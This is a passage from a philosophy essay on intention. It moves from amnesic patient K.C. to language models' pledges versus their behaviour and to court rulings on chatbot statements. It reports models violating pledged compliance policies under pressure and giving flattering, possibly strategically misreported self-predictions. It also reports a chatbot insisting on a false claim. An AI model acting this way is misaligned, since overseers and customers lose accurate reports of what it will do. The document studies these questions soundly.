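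The questionnaire gave him statements to accept or reject, whereas Tulving's question required him to come up with a scene. Gao and colleagues note that he also had trouble retelling the details of fairy tales and Bible stories, which suggests that he struggled to construct detailed episodes of any kind. So his blank answer to "What will you be doing tomorrow?" doesn't show that he couldn't have answered "Will you phone Claire tomorrow?" The second question already contains the plan, so he would only have had to decide whether to adopt it.

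K.C. could take the future into account when making choices. In *Future decision-making without episodic mental time travel*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues (2011) measured how much less a reward was worth to him if he had to wait for it. For example, someone who values $100 in a year the same as $60 now has discounted the later reward by 40%. With rewards of $100 and $2,000 and delays of up to ten years, K.C.'s discounting fell within the range of healthy people his age. Like them, he discounted the larger sum less steeply. Gao and colleagues caution that he may have made these choices by a different process, since he couldn't imagine spending the money.

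K.C. is a single case, and his brain damage extended well beyond the hippocampi. Other people with severe amnesia have different abilities and temperaments. *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* reports that when someone asked the famous amnesic patient H.M. what he would do tomorrow, he replied "whatever is beneficial". Many people with milder memory loss make and keep plans every day.

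### Where the phone call would get lost

For K.C. to make the call on Tuesday because of what he said on Monday, he would have to store the decision and recall it at the right time. He would also have to retain his reasons and be willing to drop the plan for something serious but not for something trivial. Together, these abilities make up persistent practical reasoning.

The tests show impairment most clearly in storage. After a short delay, K.C. couldn't recall where everyday objects lay on a board, and after five years at the library he couldn't recall its floor plan. He did learn some things by repetition, including how to use a computer, with trainers giving him fewer and fewer hints. He might have learned to phone a relative every Sunday in the same way. But Gao and colleagues describe such learning in K.C. as inflexible and often inaccessible in new situations, and a plan for one particular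 Tuesday doesn't allow that much repetition. He had much less trouble over a minute or so. He could still repeat Tulving's question after the long pause, and his working memory was normal. If he had decided to phone Claire right away, he could have done it.

Remembering at the right moment *that* something has to be done is a separate ability from remembering *what* it is. Psychologists who study memory for future tasks draw this distinction, as *Sleep Improves Prospective Remembering by Facilitating Spontaneous-Associative Retrieval Processes* explains. Two patients with damage to the front of the brain had lost only the first ability. In *Prospective Memory Impairment and Executive Dysfunction in Prefrontal Lobe Damaged Patients*, they had to carry out several actions once a set time had passed. Without prompting, healthy participants remembered that something was due 3.6 times on average,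 while one patient remembered once and the other never did. But when the examiner prompted them, the patients recalled or carried out 13.5 and 15 of the actions, about as many as the healthy participants did.

K.C. would probably have failed at an earlier stage. If someone had asked him on Tuesday, "Weren't you going to do something at noon?", he would have had nothing to recall. This is an inference from his other results, because the findings that Gao and colleagues review don't include a delayed task of this kind. It is also unclear whether the usual advice, to rehearse a task aloud and picture yourself doing it, would have helped him, because he found it so hard to picture himself doing something. Carlesimo, Formisano and colleagues (2010) found in *Prospective Memory in Patients with Severe Closed-Head Injury* that patients who did both remembered more of what they had to do, and that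 they gained more from this than healthy people did.

He would have kept some of his reasons and lost others. On Tuesday he would still know that people like to hear from their relatives on their birthdays, because he learned that long before the accident. But if he particularly wanted to phone because Claire had come out of hospital the week before, he would no longer know that she had. If someone asked him on Tuesday why anyone should phone Claire, he could give a good reason, but it might not be his original one.

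On the tests he took, K.C. seems to have had sound judgment about when to give up a plan. In a gambling task that rewards players for stopping the dealer at the right time, he was neither impulsive nor prone to risk-taking. He also preferred a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Most people show the same inconsistency, and one explanation is that they foresee how much they would regret losing a guaranteed gain. Either K.C. could also foresee regret, or this explanation is wrong for other people too.

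He couldn't recognise that he had already settled a question. Suppose he has plans for Tuesday and a neighbour invites him out for the whole day. He may weigh the invitation sensibly and accept it, but as far as he knows he is considering his Tuesday for the first time, so he isn't reopening a decision. Bratman's test of whether one would later regret giving up a plan doesn't fit him either, since by Wednesday he would remember neither the plan nor the outing.

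### Does he intend to phone her?

Strong cognitivism fairly readily counts K.C. as having an intention on Monday afternoon. He considers that Claire would be pleased to hear from him and concludes that he will phone her on Tuesday. If he is convinced, he has a belief about what he will do, and he holds it because the call seems worth making. On this view, an intention is just a belief of that kind. He may lose the belief by supper, but he still had the intention that afternoon, because beliefs can be brief.

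It is harder to say whether K.C. is entitled to the belief. Marušić allows the smoker to believe that she will quit because quitting is up to her. Phoning Claire is up to K.C. in that he could dial her number at noon on Tuesday if he thought of it, but he can't make himself think of it just by deciding on Monday. The smoker can keep working to make her belief true because she knows that she is trying to stop. K.C. won't know at noon that there is anything to make true. If he is aware of his amnesia, a strong cognitivist should probably say that he can rationally believe only that he will phone *if someone reminds him*. That condition is at least more informative than the cyclist's "provided I don't lapse", because the people around K.C. can act on it.

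Clark, who holds that someone who intends to act really is going to, would presumably say that K.C. believes he will phone but doesn't intend to. That would put K.C. in the same position as Anna, who sincerely believes that she will end her affair. The comparison is a little unfair to K.C., because he wants to make the call, whereas Anna's own motives work against her ending the affair.

The planning theory has the most trouble with K.C. While the conversation lasts, his decision does some of what a plan should do. If the neighbour's invitation comes up then, he can say that he has a call to make first, and he can ask for Claire's number. An hour later, the decision has no effect on what he does. A stalled engine is still an engine because engines like it normally run, but K.C.'s decisions about the next day would never last by themselves, so it is harder to call his decision a plan that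 broke down. Whether it counts as an intention depends on whether an intention has to play its role in *this* person's life or only in people's lives generally. If the point of intentions is to help people coordinate, as Bratman thinks, the stricter reading seems right, because a decision that lasts ten minutes can't help with a call the next day.

On the stricter reading, K.C. still has many intentions, such as to take the bishop, to finish his sentence and to dial the number in front of him. He can sustain practical reasoning, but only for a short time.

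### A line in a notebook

Suppose K.C. writes "Tuesday, noon: phone Claire" in a notebook. Andy Clark (not the Clark who defends weak cognitivism) and David Chalmers discussed a similar case in "The Extended Mind" (1998). Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is good, hears about the same exhibition, recalls the address, and sets off. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if she believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, he believed it before he looked it up. They stress that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts it without question.

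Otto's entry is about an address, but if a written line can be part of a belief, a strong cognitivist can say that K.C.'s practical belief about Tuesday survives in his notebook. A planning theorist has even more reason to accept the notebook, because the line would help coordinate plans. Anyone who read it could see that K.C. was busy at noon.

Otto, however, remembers to look in his notebook, whereas K.C. might leave it shut all day, so he would also need an alarm or a person to prompt him to open it. He could perhaps have learned to open it whenever the alarm rang, because he could learn routines of that sort. Gao and colleagues report that his success with the computer prompted rehabilitation methods that clinicians still use.

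The line also leaves out his reasons. If K.C. would phone just as readily after reading a line in his mother's handwriting, he is following an instruction rather than keeping a decision. He can largely remedy this by writing down his reasons too, such as "It's her birthday, and she has just come out of hospital", so that at noon he can judge for himself whether the call is still worth making.

Revision is harder to put on paper. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf objected in 2008 that a person's beliefs normally adjust to one another, while the entries in a notebook do not. Suppose Claire's husband rings on Monday evening and mentions that she will be on a plane until Tuesday night. Most people who had planned to phone her at noon would see at once that they had to change the time. K.C.'s entry will stay as it is unless he has the notebook open before he forgets the conversation. Defenders of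 Clark and Chalmers can reply that everyone overlooks such conflicts, or nobody would ever be double-booked. But people with ordinary memories also catch a great many of them without looking anything up. A shared calendar that Claire's husband could edit would help, though he would then be doing part of K.C.'s planning for him. (Software agents that keep their plans in memory files have the same problem.)

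Weiskopf's objection seems right about the notebook as a store of beliefs. It is weaker against the claim that K.C. has a plan, because a plan can be worth having even if its owner revises it badly. If K.C. knows that he will forget, writing the line and setting the alarm are means to his end, like the note on the cyclist's handlebars. By taking them, he does what a competent planner with his memory would do, so it would be odd to deny that he intends to phone.

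### What Claire can ask

On Monday, K.C. can be as answerable as anyone else. When researchers gave him moral dilemmas, he explained each answer by saying that the good of the many outweighs the good of the few. Other people with amnesia answered differently, so this was not a symptom they all shared. He also did as well as healthy people on tests of understanding what others think and feel. If he says he will phone, it is fair to ask him why he wants to and whether he means it. He could also understand that Claire might stay in for the call, which would be a reason to tell her he may need a reminder.

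Researchers needed to answer a similar question before they could test K.C. In *Consent without memory*, Craver and Rosenbaum (2018) ask whether someone with episodic amnesia can consent to take part in an experiment, given that some people with the condition keep their intellectual abilities. When New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) asked Rosenbaum whether K.C. understood the importance of what scientists were learning from him, she said she believed that "in the moment, he did." That seems to be enough understanding to answer "Will you do this test now?" If the study continues the following week, the researchers should ask him again, because he can't tell them he has changed his mind about something he doesn't remember agreeing to.

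By Wednesday, Claire can ask K.C. much less. If he hasn't phoned, he can't say that something came up or that he changed his mind. He would have to take her word that he ever said he would phone. She can fairly ask why he didn't set a reminder, as the analyst's colleague could, but only if he knew on Monday that he needed one and could arrange it. The person who was with him on Monday and knew about his memory loss may have more to explain.

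Claire would still be wrong to treat what he said on Monday as empty, because it told her something true about what he cared about at the time. *Memory as Social Glue* describes K.C. at 60 as polite, cooperative and friendly, though he rarely started a conversation. When Rosenbaum once asked him what people might do if they regretted something, he said, "Try to make it right." If Claire tells him on Wednesday that he missed her birthday, he can wish her a happy one right then.

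## Language models that pledge to follow a policy: stated plans compared with behaviour

K.C. could have carried out a plan for Tuesday if he had written it down and something had prompted him to read it. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depends on written text in a similar way. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that such a program calculates how likely each word or word fragment is to come next in a text, adds one, and repeats the process with the longer text. These probabilities depend on the program's *weights*, a very large set of numbers that developers adjust during training and normally leave alone afterwards.

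Suppose a company uses a model to check invoices. On Monday a manager asks what it will do if a supplier presses it to skip a check, and it answers, "I will follow the policy." On Tuesday a supplier does press it. If the same conversation is still running, Monday's answer is part of the text the model continues. If the conversation is new, the company's software may have copied the answer into it from saved notes. Otherwise nothing remains of the answer. The model may still follow the policy, because training may have given it a lasting disposition to do so. That disposition is in the weights and was there before the manager asked, so Monday's answer may describe it, correctly or not, but did not create it.

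### A pledge followed by pressure

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models. They first asked each model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, and kept its answer, or pledge, in context for the rest of the run. (Calling it a pledge leaves open whether a model can promise anything.) They then gave the model a workplace scenario from one of 12 regulated domains, with a list of options to choose from, and finally challenged its choice. Some scenarios also included pressure from the start, such as a deadline, an insistent manager or an argument that the rule didn't apply. Another model rated each pledge from 1 to 5 and judged whether the final choice complied with the rules.

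The 12 domains, four pressure conditions (one with no pressure) and two versions of the instructions gave 96 test items. Each of the three models completed every item five times in each of four set-ups, for a total of 5,760 runs. In the baseline set-up, the model also received a description of itself as a compliance-minded assistant (a *persona*) and "memories" of three occasions when it had resisted pressure. The table gives the baseline results, with the last column showing how much the persona and memories changed compliance.

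| Model | Average pledge (out of 5) | Complied in the end | Pledged but violated | Effect of persona and memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 4.98 | 97.1% | 2.9% | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 4.94 | 94.5% | 5.5% | +1.2 points (not significant) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.90 | 93.8% | 6.2% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Every pledge in every set-up scored 4 or 5, so the pledges couldn't be used to predict which model was most likely to give in. Gemma complied 3.3 percentage points more often than GLM (95% interval 0.7 to 6.2), a difference that showed only in their choices. Because all the models pledged to follow the policy, the *say-do gap*, the measured difference between what an agent says it will do and what it does, was the rate of violations. Kang and colleagues accept that a more specific question, such as one about the policy for a particular scenario, might have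 produced pledges that differed more.

The models also kept most of their pledges. Someone who relied on those pledges would have been right at least 93 times in 100, while the smoker's partner would have been right about one time in five. Whether the models' rate is good enough depends on the task. A company might accept one violation in 16 for late expense forms but not for patient records.

Kang and colleagues' experiment can't show whether pledging made any difference, because they asked for a pledge in every run. The models might have complied just as often without one. Charness and Dufwenberg, by contrast, included pairs who couldn't communicate as a comparison. Kang and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether an agent keeps behaving the same way when its operator replaces the underlying model but keeps its files.

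Without the persona and memories, Gemma's compliance fell to 91.2%, while the other two models hardly changed. So notes that guide one model may do nothing for another, although the other two already complied more than 93% of the time without them and had little room to improve. The memories were also fictional. The researchers wrote them and gave the same ones to every model, so Gemma was like K.C. reading a line his mother had written. Its results show that notes can guide a model, but not that a model can use notes to keep a decision of its own.

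### What a model's self-description describes

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models about their behaviour and measured that behaviour separately. During the tests, a model couldn't see its earlier answers in the conversation or in notes, so only its weights linked what it had said to what it did.

The researchers used nine sets of tests on behaviours such as bias, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. In one set, a model answers a question correctly, the user objects, and the researchers record how often the model abandons its right answer. They measured this rate separately for each academic subject and asked the model to predict its rate for each. They scored the predictions by correlation, which is 1 if the predicted rates rise and fall exactly in line with the real ones and about 0 if the two are unrelated. They tested six small or mid-sized models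 once each and three leading models both with and without a reasoning step, for twelve entries in total.

When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.04. Showing them their own results in other situations raised this to 0.19, and showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. These gains may not reflect self-knowledge, because Blandfort and Pawar also showed the models the same questions and asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do. Those answers correlated with each model's behaviour at 0.28, which is not statistically different from 0.24.

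Other comparisons gave the same impression. The average of what other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at 0.35. A separate model that read the same past results predicted better than the model that had produced them (0.28 against 0.19). Models' answers fitted their own behaviour only slightly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly draw on a general picture of how AI assistants behave, perhaps learned from text about them. The one clear effect of asking models about themselves was that, on tests where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rate about 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general.

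These results are compatible with the finding that models mostly keep their pledges, because the two studies measured different things. Suppose a model gives in to pressure 2% of the time in history, 4% in law and 12% in chemistry, and pledges never to give in. The pledge is wrong by only six percentage points on average. But Blandfort and Pawar would score it at zero, because it is the same for every subject and so doesn't show where the model is more likely to give in.

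Low scores are also stronger evidence of poor self-knowledge on some tests than on others. Models largely agree on which subjects are hard, so on tests of ability a model had almost nothing distinctive to know about itself. Models differed much more in how they followed policies while using tools, so they had more to know about themselves. But those tests involved long interactions and the models saw only the opening situation, so poor predictions are less surprising.

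The study doesn't rule out self-knowledge. When the models saw the exact questions, their answers added slightly to the predictions that could be made from other models' behaviour (a partial correlation of 0.12), though this may reflect a better reading of the questions. Leading models did no better than smaller ones at describing themselves, but the comparison was too imprecise to exclude a small improvement. Some models may also have recognised they were being tested and behaved accordingly.

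Training a model to predict its own behaviour better is also difficult. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models could learn to predict that behaviour more accurately, but the training also changed it, so their answers partly described how they had behaved before the training.

### Does reasoning first make a difference?

Many models now write out a chain of reasoning before they act or answer. If this worked like practical reasoning in people, we might expect it to bring a model's behaviour closer to what it thinks and values. The findings of two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether it has this effect.

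Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had a model called gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small maze drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They trained classifiers to read off from the model's internal activity where it "believed" it was and whether it had the key, and they inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. They then defined the belief-action gap for a move as:

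gap = expected value of the best available move − expected value of the move it made

The researchers used the decoded beliefs to calculate the values of the best move and the move the model chose. If going up is worth 3 and going left is worth 1, a model that goes left has a gap of 2. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 after the model had reasoned. The improvement doesn't seem to come from the model representing the maze more clearly, because the classifiers decoded its position less precisely after it had reasoned.

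The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while guessing among four directions would get about 25%. If the values hardly predict what the model does, it is hard to say what a move against them shows. The better fit after reasoning may also explain part of the fall in the gap.

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compared the values that models state with the advice they give. They gave models people's dilemmas and asked, for each of ten values such as security, achievement and tradition, whether advice to the person should encourage it, discourage it or stay neutral. Separately, the models wrote the advice, either straight away or after four steps of reasoning. An automated judge then identified the values in the advice and scored how well they matched the stated ones. A perfect match would score 1,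 and random ratings scored about 0.3.

On 500 dilemmas, reasoning before answering lowered the match for three of the four models. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.453 to 0.415, Llama-3.1-8B's from 0.477 to 0.432 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.442 to 0.399, while Gemini-3-Flash's rose from 0.477 to 0.498. Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", meaning that a model appears to reason from principles without acting on them. As evidence, they show that GPT-4o often mentioned values such as power and achievement in its reasoning but left them out of its advice.

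That evidence also fits a more favourable explanation. A good adviser may think about whether a job would bring someone power and decide it isn't worth mentioning. The ratings also weren't in the models' context when they wrote their advice, so the models had no earlier statement to be faithful to. If reasoning raised a consideration the quick ratings had missed, a lower match could be an improvement, as it was when the analyst held back her report after finding an error.

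The two studies can both be right. Okcu and colleagues inferred their model's values from its moves, without asking what it valued. Rakshit and colleagues compared two separate answers to the same dilemma. Neither group asked a model what it was going to do. One can know where the wall or the bookshop is without believing that one will go there, and one can value security without having a plan.

### Practical belief, forecast or neither

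On a strong cognitivist account, "I will follow the policy" expresses an intention only if it expresses a practical belief. Blandfort and Pawar's conclusion suggests that if a model's statements about itself come from a general picture of AI assistants, the sentence is instead a prediction about assistants in general, phrased in the first person.

But their results also fit a practical reading. When asked whether he will be at the wedding, Daniel thinks about the wedding and not about his record. A model might likewise answer "Would you give in?" by considering whether giving in is a good idea. It would then say "no" wherever giving in is bad, and because nothing in that answer is particular to the model, other models would say much the same. Blandfort and Pawar found roughly this pattern, so generic and flattering answers don't by themselves show that a model was making a prediction.

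The practical reading also has a problem, because a practical belief is supposed to guide action, and these answers had no chance to. Blandfort and Pawar also asked "how often", which invites a prediction, since nobody decides to give in 12% of the time. A third possibility is that the answers are neither practical beliefs nor predictions. Training may have made "I would never do that" the usual reply to such questions, whatever else is going on in the model. Blandfort and Pawar offered incentives for accurate answers but say they couldn't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting.

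There is more reason to think a pledge expresses a practical belief if it stays in the conversation, because it can then affect what the model does next. A weak cognitivist like Clark would also require that the model is in fact going to comply. In most of Kang and colleagues' runs, the model did comply. In the few others, it was more like Anna, who says she will end her affair but won't.

On the planning theory, the model would also have to resist reconsidering its choice without good reason. A planner would keep following the rules after someone challenged that choice, but so would a system that had a trained habit of compliance and no plan.

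Okcu and colleagues provide better evidence that a model can settle on a choice, though only within a single decision. They interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average, then typically stayed the same from about halfway through the reasoning. But the preference wasn't very resistant to suggestion. When they inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, its preference changed in 62.5% of cases, even when it had given its first choice a probability of at least 95%. Neutral sentences changed it in only 9.6% of cases overall.

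A person who had made up her mind would usually want a reason before changing it. But the inserted sentence appeared as part of the model's own reasoning, so the model may have had no way to tell it apart from a conclusion it had reached. K.C. would be in the same position if someone forged an entry in his notebook.

Changing the model's internal activity directly had much less effect. Pushing it towards a chosen move worked in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push. Okcu and colleagues caution that other interventions might have worked better, but their results suggest that what a model has written can strongly affect what it goes on to do.

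### Do models have intentions?

A model that predicts its own behaviour badly might still have intentions. A father who fully intends to be patient with his children may be quite wrong about how often he will shout at them. Accurate prediction doesn't require intention either. The best predictor in Blandfort and Pawar's study, at 0.53, was the average of other models' behaviour, which doesn't intend anything. Their results are a good reason not to rely on what a model says it will do, but they don't settle whether it intends to do it.

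Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models have intentions. According to Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever start from the observation that people reliably describe models as answering questions. On their view, only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so if we are justified in saying that a model answered, we are justified in saying that it has both. This depends on taking "answered" in its full sense, since people also say that an automatic door "thinks" someone is there without meaning that it has a mind.

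Patrick Butlin is more cautious. He counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose actions that help it achieve a goal over several steps, and many systems built around language models arguably do this. He thinks most of them still lack desires, because designers give them their goals and they don't develop a unified set of their own. But this is a weaker reason to deny that they have intentions, since a clerk who checks invoices only because her employer tells her to still intends to check them.

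Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, find no strong evidence that models have intentions in more than an "as-if" sense. People readily see purposes in moving triangles, and in the 1960s they saw understanding in ELIZA, a very simple chatbot. More fluent conversation may only strengthen the illusion. Daniel Dennett holds that it is often useful to treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals, as when we predict a chess program's next move by saying it wants to protect its queen. Freire and colleagues take this as a method of prediction that implies nothing about what the program is really like.

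Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein think there is good evidence that models represent the world, but they point out that a model's answers can change with the wording of the question, which makes it harder to say that it has stable beliefs. The same problem applies to plans, since it is hard to say that a model has a policy if the policy it states depends on how someone asks about it. Kang and colleagues found that compliance changed by less than one percentage point when they repeated the baseline runs in new sessions, but they used the same wording both times, so they didn't test whether rewording matters.

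In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Murray Shanahan argues that we ordinarily use the word "belief" for creatures that find things out and adjust what they do. A person asked whether a pot is full of water can go and look. A simple chatbot can't, but Shanahan denies holding that models are *just* predictors of the next word and can't have beliefs. (Millière and Buckner likewise consider it a fallacy to infer from how developers train a model that predicting words is all it does.) He thinks the word fits better if a system can also see images, look up web pages or run programs, and better still if it controls a robot. If the same goes for "intention", there is more reason to attribute intentions to a model that can approve or refuse invoices than to one that can only talk about them.

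In 2023, Shanahan and two colleagues proposed describing what chatbots say as role play. We can then say that a chatbot "intends" something without implying that it has an inner self that holds the intention, much as we talk about Macbeth's intentions without attributing them to the actor. On this view, "I will follow the policy" is a line in the part of a helpful assistant. That would explain why the pledges Kang and colleagues collected were so uniform, since any chatbot playing that part well would say it.

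The comparison with acting works less well once the model acts on its pledge, because its actions have real effects. If a model playing a careful clerk refuses an invoice, the supplier doesn't get paid, whereas nobody dies when an actor playing Macbeth kills Duncan. Suppose the model keeps up the part all week. It asks for missing receipts, turns down requests that would conflict with its pledge, and reconsiders when it learns that the policy has changed but not when someone merely insists. It would then do everything Bratman thinks an intention does. Anyone who thinks an intention is whatever does these things should say the model has one, but someone who thinks an intention also needs a subject with concerns of its own can still say the model is only playing a part. More tests of behaviour won't resolve that disagreement.

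Experiments could show whether a pledge guides a model's behaviour as a plan would, but those run so far haven't tested this directly. Researchers could ask for a pledge in only half the runs to see whether pledging changes what the model does. They could also give the model good reasons to break its pledge in some runs and bad reasons in others. A model that broke its pledge equally often for both wouldn't have much of a plan, however often it complied overall.

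Suppose the invoice model skips a check on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the manager asks it why. If the conversation or the notes still contain the pledge, it can compare its action with the pledge and offer a reason. In a new conversation without them, it would, like K.C., have to rely on her report that it had pledged anything. Even a good answer may not give the actual reason it skipped the check. In the maze, the model's preferred move usually settled hundreds of words or word fragments before its written reasoning stated a decision, and Millière and Buckner cite evidence that such reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct. To predict what the invoice model will do when the next supplier presses it, the manager should look at how it handled earlier suppliers.

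## An airline's chatbot misstates its refund terms: who answers for what a machine undertakes

A manager can check how an invoice model handled earlier suppliers, but a customer who types a question into a company's website usually has only the answer to rely on. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes one such customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto.

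Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could still get the reduced fare if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. This was wrong, and the answer linked to another page of the site where the airline stated that it didn't accept requests after the trip. Moffatt relied on the chatbot and bought a flight out for $794.98 and, five days later, a flight back for $845.38. An employee had said on the phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund within the week. In February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link.

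Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

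He found the airline negligent because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. At the bereavement fare, the two flights would have cost $979.48, including taxes and charges. Moffatt had paid $1,630.36, so the airline owed the difference of $650.88, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

Rivers didn't need a theory of machine speech to reach this result, because the chatbot had described the airline's terms rather than stated a plan of its own. Its answer was like the list that Anscombe's detective keeps, and it was mistaken because it didn't match the terms it was supposed to report.

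### Rulings from Hamm, Munich and Hangzhou

In May 2026 a German company openly made the argument that Rivers had read into Air Canada's defence. The company offers cosmetic treatments, and its directors are doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". Its chatbot had told a user that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which neither is. It also gave them two specialist titles that don't exist. A consumer association sued in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm.

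According to the judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company argued that no human decision lay behind the chatbot's answers because it worked autonomously from statistical probabilities. It added that the texts used to train the chatbot contained nothing false about the directors. The judges held that the answers were still the company's own conduct, because it had decided to use the chatbot and could control what it told people. After the association complained, the company had easily stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The judges ordered the company not to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 if it did, and gave it permission to appeal. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) takes this ruling and the one in Moffatt's case as early signs that judges will treat chatbot answers like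 any other text on a company's website.

A Munich court took a similar view of the summaries Google generates for search results. Richard Connor of Deutsche Welle reports that the judges rejected Google's argument that users could check the linked sources. Security Management reports that the court also denied the summaries free-speech protection because an algorithm produces them. So a company can be liable for a statement that judges don't regard as anyone's protected speech. Google said it would appeal.

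The machine had not undertaken to do anything in any of these cases. A case from the Hangzhou Internet Court, which Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026) reported in January, comes closer to an undertaking. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that doesn't exist. When he objected, it insisted that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's admissions information, it admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue in Hangzhou, which he did, for 9,999 yuan.

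The court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI system is not a legal person and so can't make a declaration of intent, the act by which someone legally binds himself. It also held that the offer was not a declaration by the company that ran the chatbot, because the system couldn't act as its messenger, agent or representative. Gowling WLG reports that neither side appealed and that Chinese courts now hold providers liable for such output only if they are at fault.

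The rulings are compatible even though Moffatt won and Liang lost, because Liang asked the court to enforce a promise, whereas Moffatt asked for compensation for a loss the airline had carelessly caused. Scanlon's two principles draw the same distinction in dealings between people. The principle of fidelity doesn't apply to the Chinese company, because nobody there meant to assure Liang of anything. The principle of loss prevention fits the airline, which had put the chatbot on its website to answer questions like Moffatt's. Liang's expectations were less reasonable, and the company said he had lost nothing.

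A company can also let a program make agreements for it. When a customer orders goods through a voice assistant, the seller promises to deliver them, even if no employee knew of the order at the time.

### "I will submit your claim on Friday"

Suppose the airline has since connected its chatbot to the claims system, and the chatbot tells a customer, "I will submit your refund claim on Friday." This time the chatbot has stated what sounds like a plan. It doesn't submit the claim, the deadline passes, and the customer wants to know who is responsible.

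Many philosophers would tell her to hold the people behind the machine responsible. Philip Nickel holds that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody, and that it would be absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel treat a program's statements as proxy speech acts, made on behalf of the engineers who designed it. (A *speech act* is something a person does by speaking, such as asserting, promising or ordering.) The Hamm ruling suggests that the engineers are the wrong people to hold responsible. The company said an outside firm had built and trained its chatbot, but the judges still held the company responsible for using it.

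Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that no such proxy can take over everything. Philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when people would normally hold someone responsible for an event but can't fairly hold anyone responsible. In a well-known example, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. Its manufacturer could neither predict nor control what it had learned to do. Löhr thinks that chatbots open a gap of a more personal kind, because a speaker owes the truth of a statement or the keeping of a promise to a particular hearer and not to the public at large. His argument runs roughly as follows:

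1. Anyone who asserts or promises something to a person thereby takes on a commitment to that person.
2. We can describe what advanced chatbots do only with words such as "stated" and "promised", which imply commitments of this kind.
3. The company behind a chatbot doesn't have all of these commitments.
4. The chatbot doesn't seem capable of having them.
5. So either the chatbot doesn't really speak, and we have no words for what it does, or we must widen our notion of responsibility to include it.

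Löhr prefers to widen the notion.

The third step is the most controversial. Löhr grants that if you order chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receive socks, Amazon, not Alexa, owes you an apology. But he imagines a future Alexa that learns from its owner, which Amazon sells with a warning that it will take about a year to adapt. You tell it to turn on the oven at six, and you come home to cold food. Or it "promises" to buy you a new product on release, but doesn't. Amazon's technicians find nothing wrong with the program and can't tell you why it failed to place the order. You can't complain that the product is defective, because Amazon told you it would make mistakes.

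This is plausible for a device that someone buys on those terms, but the airline's customer never agreed to put up with a learner's mistakes. Löhr excuses Amazon because nobody there controls the particular output, a reason close to the defence that failed in Hamm. He could reply that he isn't writing about legal liability, and that a payment from Amazon wouldn't settle what the speaker personally owed the hearer. But then he needs to show that there was a speaker who owed something, which his opponents deny.

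The second step is open to question too. A bank's recorded message may apologise for keeping callers on hold, but nobody thinks the recording owes them anything. In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton takes a position between Löhr's two options by distinguishing responding to norms from owning them. A language model responds to norms if it adjusts when someone corrects it and draws the expected inferences from what it has said. To own its claims, it would have to treat them as commitments for which others can hold it accountable. Leighton thinks current models do the first without the second. If so, we can say the airline's chatbot took part in a conversation about the claim without concluding that it owes the customer anything.

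### Could a chatbot promise anything?

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026), takes the option that Löhr finds less attractive. He doesn't deny that language models have intentions. He argues instead that they can't have intentions about other minds:

1. A system that learns only from correlations can't come to understand causes.
2. Standard language models learn only from correlations.
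3. To understand beliefs and intentions, one must understand what causes them and what they cause.
4. So these models have no concept of belief or intention.
5. To perform a speech act, a speaker must intend the hearer to respond by recognising that very intention.
6. So these models can't assert, promise or apologise.

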